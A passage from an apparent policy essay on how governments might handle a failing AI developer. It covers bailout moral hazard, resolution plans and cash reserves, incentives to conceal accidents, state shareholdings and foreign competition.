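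Such a purchase need not create moral hazard, since the owners and lenders have already lost their money. Whether it does depends on the price. In the financing example, the failed project is worth 40. If the government pays 40, the lenders lose as much as they would without the purchase. If its bid pushes the price up to 60, the effect is the same as covering 20 of their loss, and the owners no longer prefer the safe plan. Ramzanali warns public buyers not to bid prices up.

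He wants Congress to debate these policies now, because lawmakers in a crisis tend to choose whatever they can do quickly. Some investors may already be counting on public money. Ramzanali reports that J.P. Morgan analysts estimated how much AI investment private markets could finance and labelled the remaining $1.4 trillion "Need for Alternative Capital/Government". The analysts were discussing construction subsidies rather than rescues, but a lender could easily expect subsidies to lead to rescues.

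### A resolution plan for an AI developer

Large banks must write plans for their own failure, known as living wills. Zhang (2026), a law review article on bank failures, recommends expanding the resolution rules so that regulators are less likely to improvise bailouts in the next crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act's resolution procedure doesn't cover AI developers, but Congress could require them to write plans similar to living wills.

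*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, from the think tank New Consensus, proposes a resolution scheme for AI companies. The scheme would classify the most important ones as "Systemically Important Technology Institutions". If one failed, the government would turn it into a public research utility, funded by levies on the industry. The government would pay only for physical equipment and proven intellectual property, not for hoped-for growth.

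That rule would stop speculators from selling to the state at boom prices. But officials would still have to value the model weights, which have no reliable market price. In the financing example, lenders would escape all their losses if officials valued the weights at 40 when no one else would buy them. Calling a company systemically important could also reassure lenders, unless the law stated that the company's old debts would not pass to the new utility. The levies would make careful companies pay for reckless ones, as the German banks' insurance funds did.

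A useful plan would show officials which customers depend on the model, how long those customers need to switch, and how much it costs to run the model without developing a new one. It would also list the contracts that suppliers could cancel in a bankruptcy and the people who guard the weights. Each developer could test its plan once a year by moving a few important customers to another model.

The developer could also set aside enough cash to run the service for, say, six months. Based on the earlier figures, serving all customers for that long would cost $7 billion, before subtracting what they pay. If other creditors could not claim this reserve, the government could more easily refuse a rescue, because refusing would no longer cut off hospitals overnight. Without some preparation like this, lenders have good reason to doubt that the government would refuse.

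### Paying for a service without saving the company

If no reserve exists, the state can pay for the services it needs and leave the old debts in bankruptcy. For example, it might buy hospitals three months of service while they switch suppliers. None of that money would go directly to lenders. But a cloud provider might refuse to keep running the model until someone paid the developer's old bills, and an official in a hurry might agree to pay them. A resolution plan could prevent this by requiring suppliers to continue service for a fixed period at the normal price.

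The state could also pay the people who protect the weights. Employing 300 people for six months, at $1 million a year each, would cost $150 million, very little compared with a rescue. This would reduce safety risk without repaying any lender.

Open Markets would direct public help to workers, retirees, insurance policyholders and electricity customers whose utilities have borrowed heavily to supply data centres. Such help creates little moral hazard when the recipients had no influence over the developer's decisions. Helping accident victims has a similar advantage if the state later recovers as much as it can from the developer. Otherwise, the developer has less reason to prevent the next accident.

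### Delayed calls for help and hidden accidents

Strict terms can make a troubled company wait too long to ask for help. Suppose a developer's owners know it is seriously short of cash, but see a one in five chance that it will recover and leave them with shares worth $10 billion. Waiting is worth $2 billion to them on average. If asking for help would wipe out their shares, they will wait, even if the delay makes a collapse far more expensive for everyone else.

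A government could let owners keep a little more if they asked for help early, but that would also soften the punishment for recklessness. The law could avoid this trade-off with an automatic trigger, such as requiring a developer to begin its resolution plan when its cash fell below six months of spending. Companies would try to manipulate the figures, so outsiders would have to check them.

A developer that expects a halt and the dismissal of its leaders after an accident has a reason to hide it. This is more dangerous than hiding a shortage of cash, because a faulty model may go on causing harm. Legislators can respond by punishing concealment much more severely than the accident. Embedded evaluators, who are given the task of reporting incidents in Amodei's plan, would also help, but only if they can report to the government without the company's permission.

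### A state that owns shares

A government that takes shares in return for a rescue may treat the company leniently. Anthropic's standard for independence excludes evaluators who hold shares in the company they evaluate. By that standard, an agency that managed the state's stake should not help judge whether the developer's models are safe.

The state could hold shares without votes, set a date for selling them and leave safety decisions to a separate regulator. These steps would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the same politicians would still be responsible for both the shares and the regulator. Open Markets also worries that companies will use their high valuations to present a bailout as a good investment. A stake bought at boom prices would leave taxpayers with the losses and little chance of a gain.

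### Foreign rivals and irreversible harm

Foreign competition is a weak argument against making lenders bear losses. Some governments may support their own AI companies without conditions, and American developers could then argue that strict terms would hand the lead to a foreign rival. But in the financing example, the risky plan is worth 10 less on average than the safe one, so a country that guarantees it for free is subsidizing the less valuable plan. Leicht supports public help for AI development as a whole but doesn't want the public to carry the risks of OpenAI's business strategy.

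The argument is stronger against a halt to training, because a rival could keep working during it. A government could exempt specific defence work and supervise it closely, or negotiate similar limits with other countries. It would still have to decide whether a temporary lead was worth the added danger.

No conditions on emergency support can deter a company from causing a catastrophe that nobody survives to punish. A fee charged after a lesser disaster does nothing for the people it killed. The only conditions that help are those in force before a disaster, such as a limit on dangerous training runs or evaluators with the power to stop them. They would have to apply to every frontier developer, including profitable ones that never ask the state for money.
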